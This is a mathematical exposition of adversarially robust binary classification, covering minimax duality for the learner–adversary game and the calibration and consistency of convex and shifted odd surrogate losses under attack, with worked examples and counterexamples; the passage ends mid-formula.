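# Minimax theorems and calibration of surrogate losses in adversarially robust classification

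## The learner, the adversary and the surrogate loss

Adversarially robust classification studies classifiers whose predictions hold up when an adversary makes small changes to the inputs. The subject took shape around 2013, when Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues reported that perturbations too slight for the human eye to see can make a neural network misclassify an image. Perturbations can also be physical. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) cites an experiment in which a yellow sticker caused a network to misread a stop sign.

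The standard defence, adversarial training, alternates between two steps. For each training example, the algorithm searches for the small perturbation that harms the current model most. It then adjusts the model to lower its loss on the perturbed examples. This loss is almost always a surrogate loss, a smoother stand-in for the number of mistakes, which is too hard to minimize.

Game theory and statistical learning theory both bear on whether this procedure achieves what its users want. In game theory, training is a contest between a learner and an adversary, and minimax theorems give conditions under which the contest has a definite outcome. In statistical learning theory, the question is when a function that nearly minimizes the surrogate also nearly minimizes the errors, and calibration is the main tool for answering it. This second question was settled by 2007 for classification without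 an adversary, but adding an adversary reopens it.

### Scores, margins and surrogate losses

Each input x is a point in d-dimensional space with a label y equal to +1 or −1. The learner picks a score function f, which assigns a real number to every input, and predicts the sign of the score. The margin, yf(x), is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong, and its absolute value equals that of the score.

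We use the convention sign(0) = −1 for a score of exactly zero. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) remark in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that either choice of sign works as long as it is fixed. But if a zero score counts as a mistake for both labels, a learner that outputs zero when the labels are equally likely always errs, while predicting either label would err only half the time, as Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*.

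The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Its average over the data is the classification risk,

R(f) = P(sign f(x) ≠ y).

Minimizing this quantity directly is difficult for two reasons. First, Zhang (2004) notes in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* that the problem is typically NP-hard on a training sample, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Second, the loss is a step function, whose derivative is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, has no direction to follow. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives this second difficulty as the reason for using surrogates.

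A surrogate loss φ is a non-increasing function of the margin α = yf(x), and training minimizes the surrogate risk R_φ(f) = E[φ(yf(x))], where E denotes the average over the data. Four surrogates recur in the literature:

- the logistic loss, φ(α) = ln(1 + e^(−α)), which is cross-entropy for two classes;
- the hinge loss, φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0), which support vector machines use;
- the exponential loss, φ(α) = e^(−α), which the boosting algorithm AdaBoost uses;
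- the ρ-margin loss, φ(α) = min(1, max(1 − α/ρ, 0)), with ρ a fixed positive number.

The logistic, hinge and exponential losses are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. Bartlett and colleagues observe that if f is linear in its parameters, a convex φ makes the whole training problem convex, and efficient methods exist for such problems. The ρ-margin loss is not convex. It equals 1 for every negative margin and falls linearly to 0 between α = 0 and α = ρ, so it keeps some of the flatness that made the step function awkward.

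### The same risks under attack

Now let an adversary who knows both f and the true label move each input before the learner scores it. The adversary has a budget ε > 0 and may send x to any point x′ of the ε-ball around x, which is the set of points with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε in some chosen norm. The label stays with the example wherever the input goes. A point counts as an error if even one position in its ball receives the wrong sign, and the expected share of such points is the adversarial classification risk:

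R^ε(f) = E[ sup over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of 1{sign f(x′) ≠ y} ].

Here 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and "sup" is the largest value, or the least upper bound where no largest value exists. Replacing the zero-one loss with φ gives the adversarial surrogate risk:

R^ε_φ(f) = E[ sup over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ(yf(x′)) ].

Since φ never increases, the adversary maximizes it by seeking out the lowest margin in the ball.

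To illustrate the four risks in one dimension, let f(x) = x, so that the learner predicts +1 when x > 0. Let ε = 0.5, and let the data be four equally likely points.

| Input x | Label y | Margin | Lowest margin in the ball | Logistic loss | Worst logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | +1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | +1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| −0.2 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
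| −0.8 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Every margin is positive, so the classification risk is 0. The adversary can push the two inner points across the boundary, which makes the adversarial classification risk 1/2. The logistic risk rises from about 0.45 to about 0.65.

Pydi and Jog (2022) compare other definitions of adversarial risk in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*. Under the definition above, a classifier that makes no mistakes on clean data can still have positive adversarial risk. Zero risk is possible only if the two classes' regions lie at least 2ε apart. Pydi and Jog also found that the average in the formula is not always well defined for Borel decision regions, because enlarging a Borel set by ε can produce a set that is not Borel. Frank and Niles-Weed solved this problem by using a larger family of measurable sets, and it does not affect what follows.

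An adversarial Bayes classifier is a classifier that attains the lowest possible adversarial classification risk. Even computing one is non-trivial, as Frank (2024) stresses in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, whereas the best classifier without an adversary simply predicts whichever label is more probable at x.

### Calibration and consistency without an adversary

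The classical theory starts from a single input. Let η be the probability that the label there is +1. If the learner assigns the score α, the expected surrogate loss at that input is the conditional risk,

C_φ(η, α) = ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α),

and C*_φ(η) denotes its minimum over α (strictly, its infimum, since for some losses the best score is infinite). The corresponding minimum for the zero-one loss is min(η, 1 − η), the error rate of the better guess. For the convex losses Zhang lists both the best scores and the minimal risks, and a short calculation supplies the ρ-margin row.

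| Loss | Best score for 1/2 < η < 1 | C*_φ(η) | φ(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | ln(η/(1 − η)) | −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η) | ln 2 |
| Hinge | 1 | 2 min(η, 1 − η) | 1 |
| Exponential | ½ ln(η/(1 − η)) | 2√(η(1 − η)) | 1 |
| ρ-margin | any score ≥ ρ | min(η, 1 − η) | 1 |

The best scores are all positive when +1 is the more likely label, as one would hope, but this is not quite enough because training only approaches a minimum. Calibration also covers near-minimizers. It requires that for every η and every tolerance ξ > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any score whose surrogate conditional risk is within δ of the minimum has a zero-one conditional risk within ξ of its minimum. Bartlett and colleagues give an equivalent condition: whenever η ≠ 1/2, restricting the learner to scores of the wrong sign, zero included, must strictly raise the lowest achievable surrogate conditional risk. For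 the exponential loss at η = 0.7, the minimum risk is 0.917, at a score of about 0.42, while the lowest risk among non-positive scores is 1, at a score of 0. Any score whose risk is less than 0.083 above the minimum must therefore be positive. At η = 1/2 the definition imposes no constraint, since either label is then wrong half the time.

Consistency concerns whole functions rather than single scores. A surrogate is consistent for a given data distribution if every sequence of functions f₁, f₂, … whose surrogate risk tends to its minimum also has classification risk tending to its minimum. It is consistent, without qualification, if this holds for every distribution. The adversarial version of the definition puts R^ε_φ and R^ε in place of R_φ and R. (Older papers often use "calibration" for both properties, as Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks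 for Binary Classification*, warn. Without an adversary the looseness does no harm.)

It does no harm because of a theorem developed in Zhang's paper, that of Bartlett and colleagues, and a 2007 paper by Ingo Steinwart. For a continuous loss of the margin, calibration and consistency are equivalent. A convex loss that is differentiable at zero has both properties exactly when its slope there is negative. The logistic, hinge and exponential losses all meet this condition. For continuous non-increasing losses that tend to zero as the margin grows, convex or not, Frank's 2025 paper adds a criterion that can be checked from the table: the loss is consistent if and only if C*_φ(η) < φ(0) for every η other than 1/2. The ρ-margin loss meets this criterion.

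A strictly convex, decreasing loss can fail to be calibrated if it is not differentiable at zero. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2α) for α ≤ 0 and to e^(−α) for α > 0. At η = 0.4, the kink makes zero the optimal score. Positive scores near zero can then come arbitrarily close to the minimum expected loss while predicting the less likely label.

The proof of the theorem depends on a freedom of the learner. If f may be any measurable function, its value at one input places no constraint on its value at another, so the learner can minimize the surrogate risk separately at each input. The minimum of the average is then the average of the minima:

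inf over f of R_φ(f) = E[C*_φ(η(x))].

Wherever f has the wrong sign, the learner pays |2η(x) − 1| more than necessary in classification risk, and calibration guarantees an excess in surrogate risk at the same place. Averaging over inputs, Bartlett and colleagues obtain

ψ(R(f) − inf R) ≤ R_φ(f) − inf R_φ,

where, for a convex calibrated loss, ψ(θ) = φ(0) − C*_φ((1 + θ)/2). For the hinge loss ψ(θ) = θ when θ ≥ 0, so a function within 0.01 of the best hinge risk is within 0.01 of the best classification risk. For the exponential loss ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²), and the same 0.01 guarantees only an excess error below about 0.14. Both bounds shrink to zero with the surrogate excess, which is all that consistency needs. The converse is quick: if calibration fails at some η, place all the data at a single input with that η, and consistency fails too.

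The argument no longer holds when the learner is restricted to a limited class of functions. For example, the values of a linear function at different inputs depend on one another, and Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, caution that calibration may not suffice for consistency in such restricted classes. An adversary creates a different kind of dependence, which remains even when the learner may use any function.

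### Why overlapping balls break the argument

In terms of η, the adversarial surrogate risk is the average over x of

η(x) · sup φ(f(x′)) + (1 − η(x)) · sup φ(−f(x′)),

with both suprema running over the ε-ball around x. This expression involves the values of f on the whole ball, and the balls around nearby inputs share points. A change to f that helps at one input can therefore do damage at another.

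Suppose half the data sits at x = 0 with label +1 and half at x = 1 with label −1, and let ε = 0.6. The adversary can move the first input anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6 and the second anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6. These intervals overlap between 0.4 and 0.6, so the adversary can move either input to 0.5. If f(0.5) = m, the loss there is φ(m) for the first input and φ(−m) for the second. The adversarial surrogate risk of f is therefore at least ½φ(m) + ½φ(−m), whatever values f takes elsewhere. For the logistic loss, this bound is never below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and the function that is zero everywhere has a risk of exactly ln 2.

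Minimizing at each input separately gives a different answer. Meunier and colleagues proved that the minimal conditional risk at a single input is the same with or without an adversary, because the learner can use one constant score across the whole ball. In the example the labels are certain, so this minimum is 0 at both inputs, with a very high score on the ball around 0 and a very low score on the ball around 1. The average of the pointwise minima is therefore 0, but no function gets below 0.69, because the balls overlap and a function can't be both very high and very low on the overlap. If the inputs were more than 1.2 apart, the balls would not overlap and one function could achieve both minima, which is consistent with Pydi and Jog's 2ε condition.

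Calibration still makes sense in this setting if one considers the values of f over a whole ball instead of a single score α. A surrogate is calibrated against an adversary if, at each input, nearly minimizing the worst-case surrogate loss over the ball also nearly minimizes the worst-case zero-one loss. Calibration is still necessary for consistency, since a distribution may put all its mass on one input. It is no longer obviously sufficient, because when balls overlap, problems can arise that do not appear at any single input. Meunier and colleagues showed that no convex loss meets even this necessary condition.

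### The adversary as a player

We can recover part of the pointwise argument by viewing the adversary differently. So far, the adversary has reacted to f one input at a time, but we can equally think of it as choosing a whole new data distribution at once.

P₁ denotes the distribution of the inputs with label +1 and P₀ that of the inputs with label −1, each weighted by its share of the data. The W∞ ball of radius ε around P₁ contains every distribution that can be reached from P₁ by moving mass a distance of at most ε, and likewise for P₀. Formally, Q′ lies in the ball around Q if some coupling of the two, meaning a joint distribution of old and new positions, keeps the old and new positions within ε of each other with probability 1. Mass that starts at one input may split and move to several places. The name comes from optimal transport, the theory of how to move mass most efficiently, where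 W∞ measures the longest distance that any mass has to travel. This matches an adversary whose budget applies to each input. More familiar transport distances constrain an average, so they would let the adversary move a few points very far as long as most points stayed in place.

The adversary's choice of a pair P₁′, P₀′ from the two balls, together with the learner's choice of f, determines a payoff:

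L(f, P′) = ∫ φ(f) dP₁′ + ∫ φ(−f) dP₀′.

This is the ordinary surrogate risk of f on the displaced data. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that its largest value over the W∞ balls equals R^ε_φ(f), so the new description of the adversary agrees with the old one. The learner minimizes L and the adversary maximizes it, so the game is zero-sum.

In adversarial training, the learner chooses a classifier first and the adversary responds, which gives inf_f sup_P′ L(f, P′). In the reverse order, the adversary chooses a perturbation for every input before seeing the classifier, which gives sup_P′ inf_f L(f, P′). The reverse order is never worse for the learner. This property is called weak duality, and Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) use it in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. The order matters a great deal in many games. In matching pennies without randomization, for example,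 whoever moves second always wins. Strong duality holds when the two quantities are equal, and this shared quantity is the value of the game.

When the adversary moves first, the learner faces an ordinary classification problem on fixed data. The pointwise argument applies again, so the learner's lowest surrogate risk is the average of C*_φ(η′) over the displaced data, where η′ is the probability of label +1 after the move. If strong duality holds, the order of play makes no difference, and the maximum of this average over the adversary's options equals the lowest adversarial surrogate risk.

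In the two-input example, the adversary can send all the mass to 0.5. Both labels are then equally likely there, although the original data contained no uncertainty. Under the zero-one loss, every classifier errs on half the displaced data, so the adversary can force a risk of 1/2 even when moving first. If the learner moves first, it can hold the risk to 1/2 by predicting +1 everywhere, so the value of the game is 1/2. For the logistic loss, the same attack forces a risk of ln 2, the minimum found above.

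A saddle point is a pair (f*, P*) in which each choice is a best response to the other:

L(f*, P′) ≤ L(f*, P*) ≤ L(f, P*) for every f and every P′ in the W∞ balls.

Under the zero-one loss, predicting +1 everywhere and moving all the mass to 0.5 form such a pair. The more natural classifier, which predicts +1 to the left of 0.5 and −1 at 0.5 and to its right, makes no errors on clean data but does not form such a pair with this attack. It is a best response to the attack, since it also errs on half the displaced data, but the adversary can do better against it by moving the left input to 0.6 and the right input to 0.4. The classifier then gets both wrong, so its adversarial risk is 1.

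A game can have a value but no saddle point. If every label is +1 and φ is the exponential loss, the learner can bring the risk arbitrarily close to 0 but can't reach 0 with a finite score, so Frank and Niles-Weed allow scores of plus and minus infinity. For the zero-one loss, Pydi and Jog proved that the game in d-dimensional space has both a value and a saddle point, without either player needing to randomize. Frank and Niles-Weed later extended the result to surrogate losses.

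Practitioners train with the surrogate loss but care about classification errors, which raises two questions. The first is whether the game between learner and adversary still has a value and a saddle point when the surrogate loss sets the payoff. The second is whether a learner who solves the surrogate game, exactly or in the limit, also minimizes the adversarial classification risk.

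## 2022: no convex loss is calibrated against an adversary

Calibration analysis of surrogate losses under attack began with linear models. Bao and colleagues proved in 2020 that no convex loss is calibrated against an adversary if the learner may use only linear functions. Meunier and colleagues later let the learner use any measurable function, which can adjust its scores from one place to another much more freely than a linear function can. Every convex loss still failed because of how it treats a score of zero.

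### The condition at an even split

Suppose the two labels are equally likely at an input, so that η = 1/2. Without an adversary, either prediction is wrong half the time, so calibration imposes no constraint there. With an adversary, the probability of error rises to 1 if f is positive at one point of the ε-ball around the input and negative at another, because the adversary can then find a wrong prediction for either label. A calibrated surrogate must therefore penalize sign changes within the ball, even though neither sign is better than the other.

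The quantity to examine is the conditional risk at η = 1/2,

C_φ(1/2, α) = ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α).

Meunier and colleagues proved that a continuous loss can be calibrated against an adversary only if it is calibrated in the ordinary sense and a score of zero does not minimize C_φ(1/2, α). Since C_φ(1/2, 0) = φ(0), the second condition is equivalent to C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0). Neither condition depends on the adversary's budget ε, so a loss that violates either one is uncalibrated against the adversary for every ε > 0.

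The first requirement is necessary because the learner can always choose a function that is constant on the ball. The adversary cannot change the value of such a function, so a loss that is not calibrated in the ordinary sense is not calibrated against an adversary either.

For the second, suppose that α = 0 minimizes C_φ(1/2, α). Let f_n equal −1/n at the input x and 1/n everywhere else. For either label, the adversary can find a point with margin −1/n, so the conditional surrogate risk of f_n is φ(−1/n). As n grows, this tends to φ(0), which is the minimum by assumption. But every f_n changes sign within the ball, so its conditional zero-one risk is 1, while the minimum is 1/2.

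The two requirements are also sufficient if the loss never increases and is strictly decreasing near zero. Meunier and colleagues prove this by contradiction, but a direct argument works without the strict decrease. If f takes both signs on the ball, some score there is at most zero and another is at least zero, so the worst loss is at least φ(0) for either label. The conditional risk of f is therefore at least φ(0) for every η.

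The minimum C*_φ(η), on the other hand, never exceeds C*_φ(1/2). For any score α, the conditional risks of α and −α average to C_φ(1/2, α), so one of the two is at least as low as that. A function that changes sign on the ball therefore misses the minimum by at least

φ(0) − C*_φ(1/2),

which is positive exactly when zero is not a minimizer. Any function that comes closer than this to the minimum must keep one sign on the whole ball, and ordinary calibration then ensures that the sign is the right one.

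### Which losses pass

For a convex φ, the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is at least φ(0), so α = 0 always minimizes C_φ(1/2, α). Therefore no convex loss is calibrated against an adversary, including the logistic, hinge and exponential losses. Shifting or rescaling a convex loss does not help, because the result is still convex.

Bao and colleagues offer the intuition that when the labels are close to evenly split, a convex loss favours scores near the decision boundary, where an adversary can overturn predictions. In an illustration, the best linear classifier for a shifted hinge loss left 10.4% of the points vulnerable to perturbations of radius 0.1, compared with 1.2% for the best linear classifier for a shifted ramp loss, which is not convex.

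Non-convexity alone does not make a loss calibrated against an adversary. The sigmoid loss, φ(α) = 1/(1 + e^α), and the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at α = −1 to 0 at α = 1, are both non-convex and calibrated in the ordinary sense. Each is a constant plus an odd function, meaning a function ψ with ψ(−α) = −ψ(α). The odd parts cancel in the average, so C_φ(1/2, α) equals 1/2 at every score. Every score, including zero, is therefore a minimizer, and the necessary condition fails. Bao and colleagues note that the same symmetry makes these losses robust to randomly flipped labels. Meunier and colleagues plot the sum φ(α) + φ(−α) for several common losses, and each sum has a minimum at zero.

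The remedy is to slide the loss to the right. Write σ for the sigmoid loss and let φ(α) = σ(α − τ) for some τ > 0. Since σ(−α − τ) = 1 − σ(α + τ),

C_φ(1/2, α) = ½ + ½[σ(α − τ) − σ(α + τ)].

Because σ is strictly decreasing, the bracket is positive at every finite score and approaches zero only as α goes to ±∞. The infimum is therefore 1/2. At a score of zero the value is 1/(1 + e^(−τ)), which is larger than 1/2, so zero is no longer a minimizer.

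The table gives C_φ(1/2, α) for six losses. The values are the same for α and −α.

| Loss | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 | Minimizing scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1.13 | 2.51 | 0 |
| Hinge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 | −1 to 1 |
| Sigmoid | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | all |
| Ramp | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | all |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.51 | ±∞ |
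| ρ-margin, ρ = 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 or more, −2 or less |

When the two labels are equally likely, a learner does best under the logistic loss by giving a score of zero, but under the shifted sigmoid loss by giving a score far from zero, whether positive or negative.

Meunier and colleagues call the general family shifted odd losses, which have the form φ(α) = λ + ψ(α − τ). Here τ is positive, ψ is a continuous, non-increasing odd function that is strictly decreasing near zero, and the constant λ is large enough to keep the loss non-negative. They showed that such losses are calibrated against an adversary with any budget. The ρ-margin loss belongs to this family. With ρ = 2, for example, it is the ramp loss shifted by τ = 1. The ρ-margin loss is flat to the left of zero, so it does not meet the strict-decrease condition in their sufficiency theorem, but the direct argument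 above covers it.

Any positive shift is enough for calibration, but its size matters. For the shifted sigmoid, the gap φ(0) − C*_φ(1/2) is about 0.02 at τ = 0.1, 0.23 at τ = 1 and 0.45 at τ = 3. With a very small shift, a function that changes sign on the ball may still come close to the minimum. A large shift flattens the loss around zero. At τ = 3 the slope there is less than a fifth of its unshifted value, so gradient descent has a smaller gradient to follow.

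### A counterexample for the logistic loss

Calibration concerns one input at a time. Frank and Niles-Weed adapted the argument to a distribution spread over many inputs and so showed directly that consistency fails.

Let both classes be uniform on the same ball of radius R around the origin, each with half the data, and let ε = 2R. The labels are then pure noise, and the adversary can move any point of the ball to any other. Take the logistic loss and define

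f_n(x) = 1/n at the origin, and −1/n everywhere else.

If the label is +1, the adversary moves the input to any point other than the origin, where the margin is −1/n. If the label is −1, the adversary moves it to the origin, where the margin is again −1/n. The adversarial surrogate risk is therefore

R^ε_φ(f_n) = φ(−1/n) = ln(1 + e^(1/n)).

This is 1.313 for n = 1, 0.744 for n = 10 and 0.698 for n = 100, and it tends to ln 2 ≈ 0.693. No function can achieve a lower risk than ln 2, since that is the lowest logistic risk on this data even without an adversary. The functions f_n therefore minimize the adversarial surrogate risk in the limit.

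The adversarial classification risk of f_n stays at 1 for every n, because the adversary can move every example to a point where f_n predicts the wrong label. The optimal risk is 1/2, which a classifier achieves by always predicting the same label. Without an adversary, f_n would also have a risk of 1/2, like every other classifier on this data, because it predicts −1 everywhere except at a single point of probability zero.

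The isolated point at the origin shortens the calculation but is not essential. If a bounded function takes both positive and negative values within the adversary's reach of every input, dividing it by n gives a sequence whose surrogate risk also tends to ln 2 while its adversarial classification risk stays at 1. The function can be continuous, so the problem also arises for functions that a neural network could represent.

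The failure can also occur without noisy labels. In the earlier example, the inputs 0 and 1 have labels +1 and −1, ε = 0.6, and the lowest adversarial logistic risk is ln 2. Let f_n be 1/n at x = 0.5 and −1/n everywhere else. The adversary can move the positive input to a point with a negative score and the negative input to 0.5. The surrogate risk is therefore again φ(−1/n), and the adversarial classification risk is again 1, while the optimum is 1/2. The even split between labels arises here only because the adversary can move both inputs to the same point.

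In Frank and Niles-Weed's example, the function that is zero everywhere has an adversarial logistic risk of ln 2. It predicts −1 everywhere, so its adversarial classification risk is 1/2. It minimizes both risks, and for the logistic loss it is the only minimizer of the surrogate risk, apart from changes at points the adversary can't reach. A check that every minimizer of the surrogate risk also minimizes the classification risk would therefore reveal no problem.

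Frank and Niles-Weed prove that, without an adversary, a continuous non-increasing loss that tends to zero is consistent if and only if every minimizer of the surrogate risk also minimizes the classification risk on every distribution, provided that infinite scores are allowed. This equivalence fails with an adversary because the adversarial classification risk can be discontinuous. The functions f_n get arbitrarily close to the zero function, yet their risk is 1 and the zero function's risk is 1/2. Training produces a sequence of approximations and seldom an exact minimizer, so a guarantee about minimizers alone would be of little use.

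### How to count a score of zero

The zero function is optimal here only because a score of zero counts as a prediction of −1. Several papers instead count a prediction as an error whenever yf(x) ≤ 0, which makes a score of zero wrong for both labels. Meunier and colleagues object that this convention invalidates even the classical theorem on convex losses.

Their example puts all the data at x = 0, with labels +1 and −1 equally likely and no adversary. For any convex φ, the zero function attains the lowest surrogate risk, φ(0). If a score of zero counts as an error for both labels, this function has classification risk 1, while the lowest possible is 1/2. A sequence that repeats the zero function therefore minimizes the surrogate risk but not the classification risk. By this argument, no convex loss would be consistent even in ordinary classification, which contradicts the theorem of Zhang,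 Bartlett and colleagues, and Steinwart.

Meunier and colleagues attribute the problematic convention to Bao and colleagues and to two papers from 2021, *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues) and *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues). The two 2021 papers do use it both with and without an adversary, but Bao and colleagues mix the two conventions in a later correction to their 2020 paper. They set sign(0) = +1 for the ordinary zero-one loss, but under attack they count a score of zero as an error for either label. Frank and Niles-Weed count a zero score as an error only for label +1, which is the convention sign(0) = −1.

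The choice of convention affects how one reads an earlier negative result. A year before Meunier and colleagues, *A Finer Calibration Analysis* stated that no convex loss is calibrated against an adversary when the learner may use any measurable function. Awasthi and colleagues prove this using only a function that is zero at a suitable input. Under their convention, such a function errs on both labels even without an adversary, so the proof does not isolate the adversary's effect. The functions with scores of ±1/n do isolate it. They never output zero, so under either convention they always err when the adversary can respond, but only half the time on clean data. The negative result for convex losses over all measurable functions therefore holds under either convention.

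For smaller classes of functions, the convention for the sign of zero can change whether a convex loss is calibrated. If the learner may use only constant functions, moving the input has no effect, so the logistic loss is calibrated as long as zero has a fixed sign. If zero instead counts as wrong for both labels, the constant zero is a counterexample, and a theorem in *Calibration and Consistency* rules out convex losses for this class. Meunier and colleagues show that even with a fixed sign, convex losses are not calibrated for slightly richer classes. It is enough for the class to contain all the constants and a sequence of functions that shrinks to zero on some ball while always taking both signs there. Linear functions with an intercept meet this condition.

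### Data with zero optimal adversarial risk

Convex losses fail when the adversary can create an even split, but on some data it can't. One such case is when the lowest possible adversarial classification risk is zero, so that the learner can, at least in the limit, classify almost every ball correctly. Meunier and colleagues proved that on such data every continuous margin loss that is calibrated in the ordinary sense (such as the logistic, hinge or exponential loss) is also adversarially consistent.

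The proof has two steps, which the logistic loss illustrates. The first shows that the adversarial surrogate risk can approach zero. If a classifier with adversarial classification risk p has score a wherever it predicts +1 and −a wherever it predicts −1, its adversarial surrogate risk is at most φ(a) + pφ(−a). A large a makes the first term small, and since p can be as small as we like, the second term can then be made small too.

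The second step bounds the errors. If the adversary can cause a mistake on an example, the worst loss in the ball is at least φ(0) = ln 2. It follows that

R^ε(f) ≤ R^ε_φ(f) / ln 2.

A function with an adversarial logistic risk of 0.01 therefore misclassifies at most 1.5% of examples, and the share of errors goes to zero as the surrogate risk does. The inequality holds on any data, but it yields consistency only where the surrogate risk can reach zero. In the counterexamples above, the surrogate risk never falls below ln 2, so the inequality guarantees only that the error is at most 1.

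If ε is 0.4 instead of 0.6 in the two-input example, the interval around 0 ends at 0.4 and the interval around 1 begins at 0.6, so they no longer overlap. The function f(x) = k(0.5 − x) has a minimum margin of 0.1k on both intervals, and its adversarial logistic risk is 0.31 for k = 10 and 0.007 for k = 50. Functions that oscillate close to zero have a risk near ln 2, so they are now far from optimal.

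This guarantee depends on the learner being free to use any function, including functions with arbitrarily large scores. Awasthi and colleagues had earlier proved related results for restricted classes in *Calibration and Consistency*, but only when some function in the class attains the lowest surrogate risk of any measurable function. One of their simulations shows what can happen without this condition. They placed the positive examples on a vertical line segment 0.109 to the right of the origin, running upwards from height 0 to the unit circle. The negative examples lay on a segment 0.109 to the left, running downwards. With a budget of 0.1, a vertical boundary between the segments has no adversarial errors.

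The learner had to choose a linear function w·x whose weight vector w has length 1. Minimizing the hinge loss gave an adversarial classification risk of 7.0%, and minimizing the logistic loss gave 7.6%. Because w has length 1 and the data lie inside the unit disc, no margin exceeds 1, so the hinge loss is a constant minus the margin. Minimizing it maximizes the average margin, which depends more on the long direction of the segments than on the narrow gap between them, so the resulting w points about 78 degrees from the horizontal. Building the adversary into the loss would not help, because it lowers every margin by the same 0.1. The problem would disappear if w could be longer, because the learner could then bring the hinge risk to zero with a horizontal w.

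### The conjecture about shifted odd losses

Meunier and colleagues could not prove any loss consistent for data on which some adversarial error is unavoidable. They conjectured that shifted odd losses, which are calibrated, are also consistent, and they proved a weaker property. If such a loss is scaled to fall from 1 to 0 as the margin grows, any sequence of functions that minimizes the adversarial surrogate risk also minimizes the ordinary classification risk on data displaced by an optimal attack. Their proof uses a strong duality result for these losses.

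In adversarial training, the adversary chooses its attack after seeing the classifier, so this does not settle the matter, as it would if the adversary had to choose first. The functions f_n with scores of ±1/n show how much the order matters. When both classes are uniform on the same ball, the labels are already evenly split, so leaving every input in place is an optimal attack. f_n errs half the time against that attack, which is the best any classifier can do, but it always errs against an adversary that responds to f_n.

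The weaker property also holds for the unshifted sigmoid, which is not calibrated, so a proof of consistency has to use the shift. Meunier and colleagues expected the shift to drive the scores towards plus or minus infinity throughout the ε-neighbourhood of the data, which would exclude sequences that hover around zero. They could not prove this and left it open. Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed the conjecture in 2023.

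## 2021–2024: the game keeps its value and a saddle point under surrogate losses

Minimax theorems for this game began with the zero-one loss, for which Pydi and Jog proved strong duality in 2021. If the two labels are equally common, the value of the game has a simple formula. Match every bit of positive mass with an equal bit of negative mass, and let D be the smallest achievable share of matched pairs that lie more than 2ε apart. The value is

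½(1 − D).

If the two points in a pair are at most 2ε apart, the adversary can move both to their midpoint, where every classifier gets one of them wrong. So no learner can do better than ½(1 − D), and by the theorem some classifier achieves this bound. In the earlier two-input example, the points are 1 apart, so D = 0 and the value is 1/2 when ε = 0.6, and D = 1 and the value is 0 when ε = 0.4.

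Pydi and Jog extended the formula to unequal label frequencies. Their minimax proof for d-dimensional space shows that v(A), the mass that the adversary can bring into a region A, satisfies v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B). Huber and Strassen built a minimax theory of statistical tests on this property in 1973.

The 2021 version of the theorem, as Frank and Niles-Weed quote it, assumes that both classes have densities. The 2022 version of the paper states the result for d-dimensional space without this condition. The condition matters in practice because a training set is a finite set of points, which has no density.

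### Losses that fall from 1 to 0

In 2022, Meunier and colleagues proved a strong duality result that covers shifted odd losses, and unshifted ones such as the sigmoid, when they are scaled to fall from 1 to 0. Every such loss satisfies C*_φ(η) = min(η, 1 − η), as the zero-one loss does, and the proof uses little else.

A classifier whose adversarial classification risk is nearly minimal can be turned into a score function that equals a where the classifier predicts +1 and −a where it predicts −1. As a grows, the surrogate loss approaches 1 on every error and 0 on every correct prediction, so the adversarial surrogate risk approaches the classifier's adversarial classification risk. The lowest adversarial surrogate risk is therefore no higher than the lowest adversarial classification risk.

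The lowest adversarial surrogate risk is also no lower than the lowest adversarial classification risk. An adversary who moves first can force a surrogate risk equal to the average of min(η′, 1 − η′) over the displaced data. By Pydi and Jog's theorem, the maximum of this average is the lowest adversarial classification risk. The surrogate game therefore has a value, equal to that of the zero-one game. The optimal attacks are also the same, since the adversary maximizes the same average under either loss.

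Meunier and colleagues showed that an optimal attack exists, but not that an optimal function does. With the sigmoid or exponential loss, there may be no optimal function with finite scores.

This argument does not apply to the logistic loss, because C*_φ(η) then differs from min(η, 1 − η), and Pydi and Jog's theorem does not cover the largest average of C*_φ(η′) that an adversary can force.

### Duality for general surrogate losses

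The general theorem is due to Frank and Niles-Weed, whose 2022 paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2024. They assume four things about φ:

- it never increases;
- it is never negative;
- it tends to 0 as the margin grows;
- it is lower semi-continuous, which for a non-increasing loss means that it takes the lower value at any jump.

The theorem does not require the loss to be convex, so it covers the ρ-margin loss as well as the logistic, hinge and exponential losses. The class distributions may be any finite measures on d-dimensional space, with or without densities. The learner may use any Borel function, including functions with infinite scores.

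Under these assumptions strong duality holds:

inf over f of R^ε_φ(f) = sup over P₀′, P₁′ of ∫ C*_φ(η′) d(P₀′ + P₁′),

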